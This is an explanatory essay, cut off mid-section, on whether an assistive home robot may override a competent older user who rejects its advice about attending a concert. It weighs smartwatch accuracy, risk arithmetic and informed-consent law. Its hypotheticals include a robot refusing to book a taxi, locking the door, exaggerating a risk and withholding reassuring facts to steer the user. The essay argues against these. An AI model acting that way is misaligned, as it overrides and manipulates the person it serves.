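# When an assistive robot's health advice conflicts with the user's choice

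## What is at issue when a robot warns and the user goes anyway?

An assistive robot helps a person with daily life or health through physical help, conversation, reminders or monitoring. Engineers build many of them for older people who want to keep living at home. Such a robot is meant to look after the user's health and to help her live as she likes. Usually it can do both, as when it reminds her to take a pill she wants to take. The two aims conflict when its health advice goes against something she has decided to do. Ethicists discuss this conflict in terms from medicine and political philosophy, chiefly autonomy and paternalism. The practical question is what the robot may do once the user has heard the advice and turned it down.

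In an invented case, Marta is 76 and lives alone. She had a heart attack three years ago, is mentally competent, and understands her condition. Her home robot reads her wrist monitor and her medical notes, and it can call a taxi or message her daughter and her doctor. It advises her not to go to a concert on Saturday because the evening could endanger her heart, but she says she is going.

Any danger falls on Marta herself, and she knows what a heart attack is. That rules out the two easiest reasons for stopping someone, that she will hurt others or that she has no idea what she is doing. The case leaves open whether the robot is right about her heart.

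### Seven responses

A robot in this position could respond in seven ways, listed here in order of force.

| Response | In Marta's case | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | The robot says nothing about the risk | Neither: every option stays open, but she learns nothing |
| Inform | It tells her what the monitor and her notes show | Advisory |
| Recommend | It adds that she would do better to stay at home | Advisory |
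| Press | It repeats the advice, or puts it more strongly | Advisory, so long as every option stays open |
| Tell someone else | It messages her daughter or her doctor | Neither in itself |
| Withhold help | It declines to call the taxi | Overriding if she cannot go without the robot |
| Prevent | It locks the front door | Overriding |

Advisory behaviour gives information or a recommendation and leaves every option open. Overriding behaviour defeats the user's choice, either by preventing the act or by withholding help she cannot do without. The same refusal can be trivial or decisive, depending on what else the user can do. If Marta can ring for a taxi herself, the robot's refusal means she only has to make a phone call. If she can't manage the phone and has no other way into town, the refusal keeps her at home. A designer therefore can't tell from the program alone whether a robot that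 declines an errand is overriding the user.

A message to the daughter is hard to rank by force. It takes no option away from Marta, and the daughter may only wish her a nice evening. But she may also drive over and talk her mother out of going, or try to stop her. The robot wouldn't have overridden Marta, but it would have involved someone who might. Marta could well mind this more than a refused taxi, so ranking the robot's options by force is only a rough guide to how much she would object.

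A separate question is who sets each response in motion. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) sorts robot designs by the human's role in the decision. With a human "in the loop", the robot offers options and waits for an instruction. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself unless someone tells it otherwise. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. Depending on the design, the robot might message the daughter only if Marta agrees, at six o'clock unless she cancels the message, or regardless of what she says. Even the last design leaves her free to go to the concert, but it takes away her control over who knows about it.

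### Autonomy, wellbeing and paternalism

Autonomy is a person's capacity to govern her own life by her own reasons. (Roboticists also use the word in a different sense, for machines that run without human input.) In *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (2024), Belen Liedo, a philosopher at the Spanish National Research Council, starts from the traditional account, in which an autonomous person can understand the relevant information, reflect on it critically and decide for herself. In Liedo's own relational account, autonomy develops within a person's relationships and circumstances, and other people can strengthen or weaken it.

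Formosa divides the conditions for autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence covers skills and attitudes, such as being able to reflect on one's values and trusting oneself to act on them. Authenticity means that those values are really one's own and do not come from manipulation or coercion. Formosa adds that a person needs a decent range of options, and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A man stuck in a pit can choose only when to eat, when to sleep and when to scratch his ear, so he has very little autonomy even though he makes those choices freely. Refusing Marta the taxi does not impair her judgement, but it leaves her with fewer options if the taxi was her only way out of the house.

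*Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) defines human autonomy for engineers as the ability to act independently and to decide freely about oneself, without coercion or outside pressure. Wilson divides it into independence, choice, control over one's surroundings, and identity, meaning the goals and beliefs that make up who a person is. He also observes that a robot can damage independence by helping too little or too much. Declining an errand can therefore reduce the user's independence.

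Marta's decision would count as an exercise of autonomy on all these accounts, provided that it is informed and her own. The accounts also explain why a robot that never interferes isn't automatically a good one. Liedo separates autonomy from freedom because a guarantee against illegitimate interference may protect a user's freedom without supporting her autonomy. If the robot detected something alarming in the wrist readings and didn't tell Marta, she would be free to go, but she would be deciding without a fact she might have wanted.

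Wellbeing is harder to define. Liedo defines it, for the purposes of assistive robots, as the expansion of a person's possibilities for pleasure and health, though what gives pleasure varies from person to person. This is more objective than equating wellbeing with whatever Marta prefers, which would mean the robot could never be right about her wellbeing when she disagreed. Under Liedo's definition, the concert is part of Marta's wellbeing because it gives her pleasure, while the risk to her heart concerns her health. Her choice on Saturday therefore does not simply set her autonomy against her wellbeing, and a robot that considers only her heart leaves out some of the good it is supposed to promote.

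Paternalism is interference with a person against her will for the sake of her own good. Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher whose 1972 definition Liedo calls classical, sets out the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, Z when three things hold:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X acts without Y's consent.
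- X's only reason is the belief that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

A bare warning about Marta's heart fails the first condition because it leaves her as able to go as she was before. It therefore doesn't matter that she didn't ask for the warning or that the robot gives it for her benefit. Dworkin likewise holds that the health warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with smokers' liberty or autonomy. A locked door meets all three conditions because Marta can't leave, she hasn't agreed to the lock, and the only reason for it is her own health.

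The responses in between are harder to classify. Dworkin counts lying among the clear cases of interference, along with threats of bodily compulsion, imposing conditions, and withholding information a person has a right to have. By this definition, a robot can press its advice truthfully without being paternalistic, but doubling the risk figure to frighten Marta is paternalistic. Even silence, the mildest response in the table, is paternalistic if Marta has a right to know what the monitor shows and the robot hides it to spare her the worry.

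Withholding the taxi resembles two examples Dworkin uses to show how tricky the first condition is. In one, a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and Dworkin leaves it open whether she has limited his liberty. In the other, a father who doubts a child's ability to handle money leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. Dworkin sees no interference with liberty in that case, and the child had no legal claim to the money. Marta's position seems stronger than the child's, because she has the robot to do things like call taxis, and a refusal denies her a service she had reason to count on.

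Consent and motive can also change whether an act is paternalistic. If Marta agreed last year that the robot should tell her daughter about heart trouble, and still agrees, the message is not paternalistic. If the manufacturer makes the robot refuse the taxi because the company fears a lawsuit, the refusal isn't paternalism by Dworkin's third condition, though it restricts Marta just as much. A user might therefore resent some restrictions that aren't paternalistic.

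Some philosophers define paternalism more broadly. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on her liberty, and it includes acts that are merely indifferent to her values or preferences. By this definition, a robot that badgers Marta all week might well be paternalistic, even if everything it says is true and she is free to leave. The two definitions classify the warning and the lock the same way, but they can differ on whether pressing her is paternalistic. Neither settles whether paternalism is wrong, and soft and hard paternalists disagree over whether it is ever justified towards a competent, informed adult.

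### What present robots can do

ROB-IN is a useful example because it was meant for older adults much like Marta, who live at home, are cognitively competent and do not depend on others. The publicly funded Spanish research project was scheduled to run from December 2021 to November 2024. CIT UPC's *ROB-IN* (2023) lists the partners as a robotics institute and a speech-technology centre in Barcelona, the care cooperative Suara and the data company Datision, and gives the budget as about €162,000. The planned robot would bring objects, help with eating and drinking, prompt calls to relatives, show family photographs, run physical and mental exercises, and gather information for carers. On the ROB-IN website, the partners describe their aim as enabling technology, not a finished robot. Early working sessions with carers covered tasks such as picking up glasses and keys from the floor and giving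 reminders.

The last function, gathering information, comes closest to the concert case. A carer could set some patterns in the robot's behaviour and receive reports on changes in the older person's habits and routines. CIT UPC also mentions early diagnosis of physical and mental problems, which sounds much like Marta's robot. Liedo, who argues that robots of this kind should never act paternalistically on their own, describes ROB-IN more narrowly. It would collect health-related data from behaviour and routines, without biometric markers, and pass information to the user's physicians, but it would make no decisions based on expert health information. Marta's robot goes well beyond this description because it uses a wrist monitor to reach a verdict about Saturday.

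ElliQ, a talking tabletop device from Intuition Robotics, is probably the best known of the products in use in 2026. It has a moving, light-up head and a touchscreen, and it starts conversations without waiting for a command. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the New York Post, says users can set health goals, track their weight or blood pressure, and get reminders to take medicine, drink water or go for a walk. With the user's consent, ElliQ can alert family or carers to certain health problems. It is not a medical device, and it can't call the emergency services directly.

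New York State has placed about 900 ElliQ robots, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*, which describes a 78-year-old woman who uses hers to schedule telehealth visits. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) announced that Washington State offers the device to eligible Medicaid recipients who receive care at home. The company's figures for wellness and loneliness are very favourable, but they come from a press release. Independent evidence on health is not yet available. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks, so that researchers can see how they use it to manage their health at home.

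Mobile robots are further behind. A University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting one called Stretch 4 in a couple's apartment in Durham. An Associated Press reporter visited them for ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). Several times a day, the robot rolls out of the hallway and asks the husband whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it plays a workout video on its screen. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. He has dementia, so his case differs from Marta's, but he can decline when the robot asks him to exercise.

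A robot can already stay silent, inform, recommend or press with little more than a speaker and software. Reminders and suggested walks are recommendations, and pressing is a short step further. One ElliQ owner told the New York Post that if she mentions a sore back, the device asks about it later. A similar program could bring up a concert at every meal, and it would have plenty of chances, since Origo reports an average of 41 interactions a day in New York's programme. Wilson's *Assist* design grades such prompts into four levels of help, which are supportive words, indirect suggestions, direct suggestions and gestures. It matches the level to how much help the user seems to need with a task she is trying to do, whereas Marta's robot would be raising the level against her wishes.

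A robot can also tell someone else, as ElliQ does with consent and as the ROB-IN partners planned. Withholding help is technically even easier, because any robot that runs errands can be programmed to decline one. Withholding help would affect users most when the help is physical, because a user who can't lift a cup depends on a robot that holds it for her in a way that nobody depends on a reminder.

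None of these robots is built to hold a person back, and the Associated Press reporter notes that humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes and could fall and injure a frail person. It would be simpler for a developer to connect a home robot to an electronic door lock. Software-controlled locks are ordinary consumer goods, so this would require no advance in robotics. Marta's robot isn't connected to a lock, so the most it can do by itself to stop her is refuse to call the taxi.

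The warning is the least familiar part of the case. ElliQ can record blood pressure, and the Spanish technology centre Eurecat has shown a home robot that adapts its care, such as an exercise routine, to the user's monitored health or mood. To advise against a particular concert, though, a robot would have to estimate from wrist readings and medical notes how a single evening out would affect one woman's heart.

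## How well can the robot know that the concert is dangerous?

Marta's robot has to take four steps before it can advise her to stay at home. It reads a signal from her wrist, infers a heart condition from the signal, estimates how likely that condition is to harm her on Saturday, and turns the estimate into advice. Each step can go wrong. The signal may be poor or missing, she may not have the condition, the estimate may rest on studies of people unlike her, and the advice may ignore her reasons for going. If the software mistakes a few harmless extra beats for a rhythm disorder, the risk estimate and the advice will both rest on a false diagnosis, however carefully the robot produces them.

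### From wrist signal to diagnosis

Most wrist monitors use photoplethysmography (PPG). An optical sensor detects changes in blood volume under the skin, and software calculates the pulse's rate and regularity. Some watches can also record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The wearer usually has to start that recording herself by touching the watch with a finger of her other hand, and it lasts 30 to 40 seconds (Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, 2026).

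A watch's pulse sensor also checks the rhythm only intermittently, to save power, and generally stops when the wearer moves or the strap is loose, according to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025). An early Apple Watch algorithm analysed one minute of pulse data every two hours. If the pulse looked irregular, it sampled every 15 minutes, and it alerted the wearer once five samples out of six were irregular. An unbroken episode would have to last at least an hour and a quarter to set off the alert. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) describes a pilot study that used stroke patients' implanted heart monitors to check what the watches missed. Detection depended on how long the episode lasted and how long the patient wore the watch, and it was better in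 patients who charged the watch less often. If Marta's monitor was charging on Friday night, the absence of alerts is little evidence that her rhythm was normal.

Wearables are best at detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies with about 17,350 patients. It found that smartwatches flagged 95% of people with the condition (sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 97% of people without it (specificity), and that 92.5% of alerts were correct (positive predictive value). However, the individual studies varied widely, and there were signs of publication bias. Many also recruited hospital patients about to be treated for atrial fibrillation, so the condition was much more common among them than among people who simply own a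 watch.

Accuracy drops in more ordinary conditions. Stump and colleagues cite a real-world comparison of five devices in which sensitivity ranged from 58% to 85% and specificity was about 70%. Between 17% and 26% of the recordings were inconclusive, although a cardiologist could read nearly all of them. *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes an algorithm for Apple Watch data that reached 98% sensitivity and 90% specificity in patients undergoing cardioversion, a procedure that restores a normal rhythm. Among outpatients who reported having atrial fibrillation, both figures fell to about 68%.

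The best-known studies are very large, but few of their participants resemble Marta. The Apple Heart Study, which Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues published as *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (2019), enrolled 419,297 people with a mean age of 41. Johnson and colleagues give a mean age of 35 for the 187,912 people in the Huawei Heart Study and a median of 47 for the 455,699 in Fitbit's. The accuracy of the alerts in the Apple study also depends on how it is measured. According to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, 84% of alerts were right when an ECG patch was recording at the same time. But of the 450 people who returned a usable patch after an earlier alert, only 34% showed atrial fibrillation while wearing it. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, and the patches arrived by post, so a patch that recorded none doesn't prove that the earlier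 alert was false.

For a 76-year-old, a smaller Dutch trial called EQUAL is more informative. Its report, *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026), covers 437 patients aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke and a median age of 75. Half of them, chosen at random, wore an Apple Watch for six months. Apple lent the watches, and a foundation paid for the trial. Doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the group receiving standard care. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* adds that 37 patients had at least one watch ECG initially labelled as atrial fibrillation, but only 20 of them turned out to have it, a positive predictive value of 54%.

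Even a correct alert would be about a different danger from the one in Marta's history, a heart attack, in which part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply. Doctors look for signs of a heart attack in a section of the ECG called the ST segment. Stump and colleagues report that no wearable has a built-in algorithm to interpret changes in that segment, and that a watch's single-lead ECG can rarely diagnose a heart attack by itself. A patient can move an Apple Watch around her body and make nine separate recordings that compare well with a hospital ECG. Those recordings might help identify a heart attack under way on a Friday, but they wouldn't predict one on Saturday. The robot can probably learn more about Marta's risk of another heart attack from the record in her notes of the one she had three years ago than from any device on her wrist.

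Atrial fibrillation is dangerous mainly because it can cause strokes over months and years, and the usual question is whether to take anticoagulants. Stump and colleagues know of no published trial in which smartwatch screening reduced strokes. If Marta's monitor detected an irregular rhythm, the robot would have good reason to suggest that she see a doctor, but much less reason to single out the concert as dangerous. Guidelines require a doctor to review an ECG before anyone diagnoses atrial fibrillation.

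### Can an evening trigger a heart attack?

To judge Saturday's risk from Marta's history, the robot also needs to know whether an exciting evening can trigger a heart attack. Researchers often study triggers with a case-crossover design. In *Immediate risk of myocardial infarction following physical exertion, tea, and coffee*, for example, interviewers in Thailand asked heart attack patients what they had been doing in the hour before the attack and how often they usually did it. Because this design compares each patient with their own usual habits, differences in age or sex between people can't distort the result. However, the method relies on memory, and interviewers can't question patients who died.

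Physical exertion is a fairly well-supported trigger for heart attacks. *Association Between Preinfarction Angina and Culprit Lesion Morphology* cites INTERHEART, a study covering 52 countries, for a 2.31-fold increase in risk with exertion, and a case-crossover study in which the risk rose with the intensity of the effort. How this applies to Marta depends on whether she will be sitting in a concert hall or standing in a field, which her health data don't show.

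The evidence on strong emotion is more varied. *Acute Stress Decreases but Chronic Stress Increases Myocardial Sensitivity to Ischemic Injury* reviews studies in which many patients had an emotional episode about two hours before a cardiac arrest. *Behavioural Cardiology* describes a randomised experiment in which briefly provoking participants to anger made their arteries dilate less well. However, anger and the pleasure of music may affect the heart quite differently, and most heart attacks may have no noticeable trigger. In *The Broken Heart*, only 14 of 52 heart attack patients reported a trigger, which was emotional in seven cases.

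Football matches are more like a concert, because they intensely excite many people at a known time. *Negative Impact of the UEFA European Soccer Championship on Central Hemodynamics* summarises a study by Wilbert-Lampen and coworkers, who compared days when Germany played in the 2006 World Cup with other days. Acute cardiovascular events were two to three times as common on match days, and the risk was highest in the first two hours after kick-off. The increase was 3.26-fold in men and 1.82-fold in women, but deaths from heart attacks did not rise. *Healthy Minds for Healthy Hearts* reports 25% more heart attack admissions on the day England lost to Argentina on penalties in 1998 and the two days after it. There was no such increase around England's other matches.

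However, *Christmas, national holidays, sport events, and time factors*, which uses Swedish heart attack data from 1998 to 2013, found no higher risk during sports events, even on days when the Swedish team was playing. The researchers had expected an increase, and suggest that hosting the 2006 World Cup may have made emotions in Germany unusually strong. Of three studies of football tournaments and cardiac arrest in *Anxiety, Mental Stress, and Sudden Cardiac Arrest*, only one found an increase. Hospital figures could also miss a real effect, because some people with symptoms may wait until a match ends to seek care. *Watching the Game, Skipping the Hospital* cites a 20.6% drop in emergency visits during derby matches in Lisbon.

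These results suggest that very intense excitement can raise the risk for a few hours, at least in some people, but they don't give the robot a figure to apply to Marta. Studies that compare whole populations on different days can't separate the effects of excitement from those of drink, lost sleep or noise, so they don't show whether loud music has any effect of its own.

No study appears to have measured how often concerts trigger heart attacks. The nearest evidence comes from first-aid records. *Prediction modelling studies for medical usage rates in mass gatherings* lists a 1999 American study of 405 concerts with about 4.6 million attendees, of whom 1,492 became patients. The review gives a mean rate of 2.1 patients per 10,000 attendees for all complaints, though the raw totals give 3.2. *Glastonbury Festival* cites a review that counted 722 deaths at music festivals between 1999 and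 2014, 82% from trauma and 13% from drug overdoses. Few of those deaths could have been heart attacks, but festival crowds probably include few people like Marta. Czepiel, Fink and colleagues (2025), in *Audio‐visual concert performances synchronize audience's heart rates*, monitored concert audiences to see whether their heart rates moved together, which has no obvious bearing on whether anyone was in danger.

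### Relative and absolute risk

Suppose the robot tells Marta that the concert will triple her risk of a heart attack. The factor of three is a relative risk, the ratio of her risk at the concert to her risk at home. Marta can't judge how alarming that is without knowing the absolute risk, her actual chance of a heart attack during the evening.

The figures here are invented. Say that a person with Marta's history has a 5% chance of another heart attack in a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so if every hour carries an equal share, the hourly risk is 0.05 ÷ 8,760, or about 5.7 in a million. If the evening lasts *h* hours and multiplies the risk by *R*, the risk it adds is

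(*R* − 1) × *h* × 5.7 in a million.

| Effect of the concert | Risk over four hours | Risk added by going |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 44,000 | None |
| Triples the risk | About 1 in 15,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Multiplies it by ten | About 1 in 4,400 | About 1 in 4,900 |

If the concert raised Marta's risk 1.82-fold, the increase that Wilbert-Lampen's team found for women, it would add about 1 in 53,000 to her chance of a heart attack. If she went to a concert every week at triple the risk, her chance of a heart attack over the year would rise from 5% to about 5.2%. "Triple" and "1 in 22,000" describe the same increase in risk from one concert, and which one she should hear is a question about informed consent.

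The result depends on the estimate that Marta's annual risk is 5%. If it is really 10%, every figure in the table doubles. Her risk also varies over the year. If she developed chest pain at rest on Friday, her hourly risk might be far above average. If it were 100 times higher, four hours at home would carry a risk of about 1 in 440, and four hours at the concert, at triple that, about 1 in 150. Both would be dangerous, and the robot should urge her to get medical help at once. Advice simply to stay at home fits neither case very well, because it reduces her risk very little on an ordinary Saturday and leaves her without treatment when she has alarming symptoms.

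### How often would the alarm be right?

The robot might still be useful if it could pick out the few evenings when Marta's heart was in trouble. How much she should trust its alarms would depend on how rare those evenings are as well as the robot's accuracy.

Suppose that 1% of evenings are truly dangerous for her. The robot raises the alarm on 90% of the dangerous evenings (its sensitivity) and correctly stays quiet on 95% of the safe ones (its specificity). Over 10,000 evenings:

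- 100 evenings are dangerous, and the robot raises the alarm on 90 of them.
- 9,900 evenings are safe, and the robot raises the alarm on 495 of them.
- The robot therefore raises 585 alarms, and 90 of them, about 15%, are right.

False alarms outnumber true ones because safe evenings far outnumber dangerous ones. If the robot checked every evening, it would raise about 21 alarms a year, of which roughly three would be right, and Marta might well stop listening. An alarm still raises the chance that the evening is dangerous from 1% to 15%, while the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1%. A 15% chance could justify phoning a doctor, but it is a weak basis for telling Marta that the concert is dangerous, since the odds are more than five to one that it isn't.

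The same arithmetic helps explain why watches do worse outside hospitals. With the sensitivity and specificity that Barrera and colleagues report, about 97% of alerts would be right if half the wearers had atrial fibrillation, but only about 24% if one in a hundred had it.

A designer can reduce false alarms by making the robot wait for stronger evidence, but then it will miss more dangerous evenings. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous evening compared with spoiling a safe one. Whoever sets it is therefore judging what matters in Marta's life, probably without having met her.

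### What the health data leave out

The robot has data about Marta's heart but not about how much the concert matters to her. She may have waited years to hear this singer, or she may be going only because a neighbour had a spare ticket. The medical risk is the same either way, but the evening could be worth much more to her in the first case. The data also don't show what she would do instead. If she would spend another Saturday alone, staying at home has a downside that the wrist monitor doesn't measure.

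The concert might even be good for her health. *The art of life and death* (Fancourt and Steptoe, 2019) followed 6,710 adults in England aged 50 and over for 14 years. At the start, participants said how often they went to museums, galleries, exhibitions, the theatre, concerts or the opera. Of those who never went, 47% died during the study, compared with 27% of those who went once or twice a year and 19% of those who went every few months or more. Based on hazard ratios, which compare the groups' rates of dying over the whole period, the risk of dying was 14% lower for occasional visitors (hazard ratio 0.86) and 31% lower for frequent ones (0.69) than for people who never went.

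An association like this doesn't prove that concerts prolong life. Illness keeps people at home, so a failing heart could cause both the missed concerts and the early death. Tickets cost money, and richer people tend to live longer anyway. Such differences clearly matter here, because the raw death rates are much further apart than the adjusted hazard ratios. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but people who go out a lot may also be more energetic or sociable in ways the questionnaires didn't capture.

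Later research has the same limitation. Jensen, Pirouzifard and Lindström (2023), in *Arts and culture engagement and mortality*, linked a 2008 postal survey of 25,420 adults in southern Sweden to death records covering about eight years. They looked separately at deaths from cardiovascular disease, which bear more directly on Marta's case. But the participants chose whether to go to the theatre, the cinema or an exhibition, so the study can't rule out that healthier people were more likely to go. A trial that randomly assigned people to cultural outings would deal with that problem.

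Even if the benefit is real, it comes from a habit kept up over years, and one concert would add very little. The robot therefore shouldn't tell Marta that going will help her live longer. She still has a good reason to go, because she expects to enjoy herself.

### Factual errors and disagreements about value

If the robot tells Marta that the concert adds a 1 in 50 chance of a heart attack, and the true figure is closer to 1 in 22,000, it has made a factual error. Better data could correct the error, and her cardiologist might spot it at once. Marta can make factual errors too, such as believing that three years without trouble mean she is no longer at risk.

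Suppose she and the robot both accept that the risk is 1 in 22,000, but the robot still recommends staying at home and she still wants to go. They disagree about whether an evening of music is worth that risk. More readings from her wrist won't resolve this, because neither of them is mistaken about what the readings show.

The word "dangerous" makes the two kinds of disagreement easy to confuse, because it can mean either that something carries a certain chance of harm or that the chance is too high to accept. A cardiologist knows more than Marta about the chance of harm, and a good enough robot might too, but neither has special knowledge of how much risk a concert is worth to her.

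An argument about Saturday is likely to mix the two. One way to separate them is to ask whether Marta would change her mind if she accepted the robot's figure. If she would stay at home on learning that the added risk was 1 in 50, the accuracy of that figure matters a great deal. If she would go anyway, a more accurate monitor wouldn't settle the argument.

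## What must the user be told, and what needs her consent?

Marta can't decide whether the concert is worth the risk unless she knows roughly what the risk is. Under medicine's rule of informed consent, a doctor may treat a competent adult only if the patient agrees voluntarily and knows what she is agreeing to. The rule covers much of what the robot does to Marta, but not her own decision to go out.

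### The elements of consent and refusal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as a transaction in which one person allows another to do a particular thing to her. Five elements make it valid:

- Capacity: she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision.
- Disclosure: whoever wants her consent tells her the relevant facts.
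- Understanding: she grasps what those facts mean.
- Voluntariness: she decides without coercion or manipulation.
- Authorisation: she gives the other person permission to go ahead.

The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress use a longer list, which Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* reproduces. It adds a recommendation and separates deciding on a plan from authorising someone to carry it out. On their account, advice is a normal part of informed consent, so a robot doesn't overstep merely by recommending that the user stay at home.

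Disclosure doesn't guarantee understanding. A consent form that lists every serious risk may be too long for anyone to take in, and a doctor who explains a prognosis in obscure Latin hasn't informed the patient. A robot could easily fail in the same way, by reading Marta every figure from her wrist monitor without helping her understand what the figures mean for Saturday. If a patient misunderstands an important risk, the doctor should try again. If she still doesn't understand, some philosophers think her consent is invalid, while others think a fair opportunity to understand is enough.

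Informed refusal is a competent person's decision, made with the relevant information, not to follow health advice. The Doctors Company's *Informed Refusal*, guidance from an American malpractice insurer, advises practitioners to take as much care over a refusal as over consent. They should try to find out why the patient is refusing, because she may have misunderstood what the treatment involves or costs, and they should assess and record her capacity. The robot could likewise ask Marta why she is going, and correct her if she has misunderstood the risk but not if she says she loves the singer.

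A refusal also counts even when it is badly informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a competent patient who misunderstands a simple medical fact and refuses urgent surgery that would prevent a moderate disability, with no time for anyone to correct the mistake. Medical practice still forbids doctors to operate on him by force, although some philosophers would allow it. Neither an uninformed "yes" nor an uninformed "no" gives a doctor valid permission. If the robot explained the risk badly and Marta went out misunderstanding it, the robot would have failed her, but it still wouldn't have the right to stop her.

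### What needs Marta's consent

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* starts from the idea that competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Marta needs nobody's permission to go to a concert, because going violates nobody's rights, but the robot needs her permission for several of the things it does to her.

| Act | Who does it | What it calls for |
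|---|---|---|
| Recording her pulse at home | The robot | Her consent, knowing what it records and when |
| Combining her pulse with her medical notes to judge her plans | The robot | Her consent, knowing that it will comment on her evenings as well as her heart |
| Messaging her daughter or doctor | The robot | Her consent, knowing who will learn what |
| Locking the front door | The robot | Her consent, if she can give it in advance at all |
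| Going to the concert | Marta | Information about the risk |

A designer could easily confuse the last row with the others. Suppose the robot won't call the taxi until Marta has pressed a button marked "I accept the risk". Pressing it only authorises the robot to book a car, even though the button looks like a consent form. A record that she heard the warning might help the manufacturer in a lawsuit, but it doesn't benefit Marta. Requiring her to press the button also suggests that she needs permission to leave her own home.

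Monitoring may need Marta's consent even though the robot can watch her without touching her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intimate cancer examination without consent is a serious wrong, but a doctor's studying a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk may not be a wrong at all. That doctor looks for a few seconds in a clinic the patient has chosen to visit, while the robot watches Marta in her home for months and keeps a record.

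Liedo divides privacy into data protection and intimate privacy, which means being left alone when one wants to be. People need intimate privacy to reflect and to feel safe, so losing it can weaken their autonomy even if no data leave the house. She cites Yang and colleagues, who found that a robot's gaze, its distance and how clearly it signals its intentions all affect people's sense of privacy. They recommend that a robot turn away when someone is naked or seems to be having a private conversation. Liedo adds that the user should always be able to send the robot away or make it stop.

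### Which risks are worth mentioning?

The leading British case on what doctors must disclose is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which makes a large baby more likely. She faced a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention it. The doctor told the court that she generally kept this risk from patients because most would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. Montgomery's son was born with serious disabilities, and the court held that the doctor should have told her about the risk.

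The judges decided that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of "material" risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. Under the older approach, doctors had to disclose only what a responsible body of their colleagues would have disclosed. The court accepted that doctors are the experts on what the risks are, but denied that this expertise settles which risks a patient should hear about, because she may have non-medical reasons for caring about them.

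Whether a risk is material depends on more than its probability. The court also considered how bad the harm would be, how it would affect the patient's life, how much the benefit matters to her and what the alternatives are. The risk of one type of nerve injury to Montgomery's baby was only about 1 in 500, but shoulder dystocia was also dangerous and traumatic for the mother, and a caesarean would have avoided it.

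If the same test applied to Marta's robot, the robot might not have to warn her at all. On the invented figures used earlier, the concert adds about 1 in 22,000 to her chance of a heart attack. A heart attack is very serious, but many reasonable people with her history might think the added risk too small to matter. The second half of the test could change the answer if Marta has asked to hear about anything that might affect her heart, because the robot then knows that she would think the risk significant. If she had chest pain at rest on Friday, the risk would be far higher and almost anyone would want to know.

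*Montgomery* requires doctors to explain the risks of the treatment they recommend and of reasonable alternatives. Under the same rule, the robot would have to mention the drawbacks of its own advice to stay at home, such as a lonely evening and a missed performance. It would also have to mention safer ways of going.

In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court later limited the alternatives a doctor has to discuss. The case concerned a man of 39 who died of a cardiac arrest the day after he left hospital. His cardiologist hadn't mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs because she didn't consider them a reasonable treatment for him, and a responsible body of medical opinion supported her. The court held that she wasn't negligent. In its example, a doctor who reasonably rules out six of ten possible treatments needn't discuss those six, but must explain the other four,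 and also the option of no treatment if that is reasonable. By analogy, the robot needn't list every possible precaution. But it couldn't leave out a sensible one, such as booking a seat, just because it would rather Marta stayed in.

The court in *Montgomery* allowed doctors to withhold a risk if telling the patient would seriously damage her health, but warned them not to use this exception to stop her making a choice they disagree with. Montgomery's doctor had withheld a risk because patients who knew about it would make what the doctor considered the wrong choice. A robot could steer Marta in much the same way by withholding a reassuring fact. For example, it might tell her that the concert triples her risk but leave out how small the tripled risk is, because she would go if she knew.

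Neither judgment binds the robot, because both set out a doctor's duty of care to a patient, and a concert isn't medical treatment. If a heart clinic supplied the robot, the clinic's doctors would still owe Marta their usual duties, but the manufacturer's liability for a bad warning would depend mainly on other areas of law, such as product liability. *Montgomery* is still a useful standard for a designer, because the court based it on a competent adult's right to decide which risks to take with her own health.

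### A poor warning and a better one

Here is a warning that Marta's robot might plausibly give:

> "Your heart data show that Saturday's concert is dangerous. Going out will triple your risk of a heart attack. I strongly advise you to stay at home."

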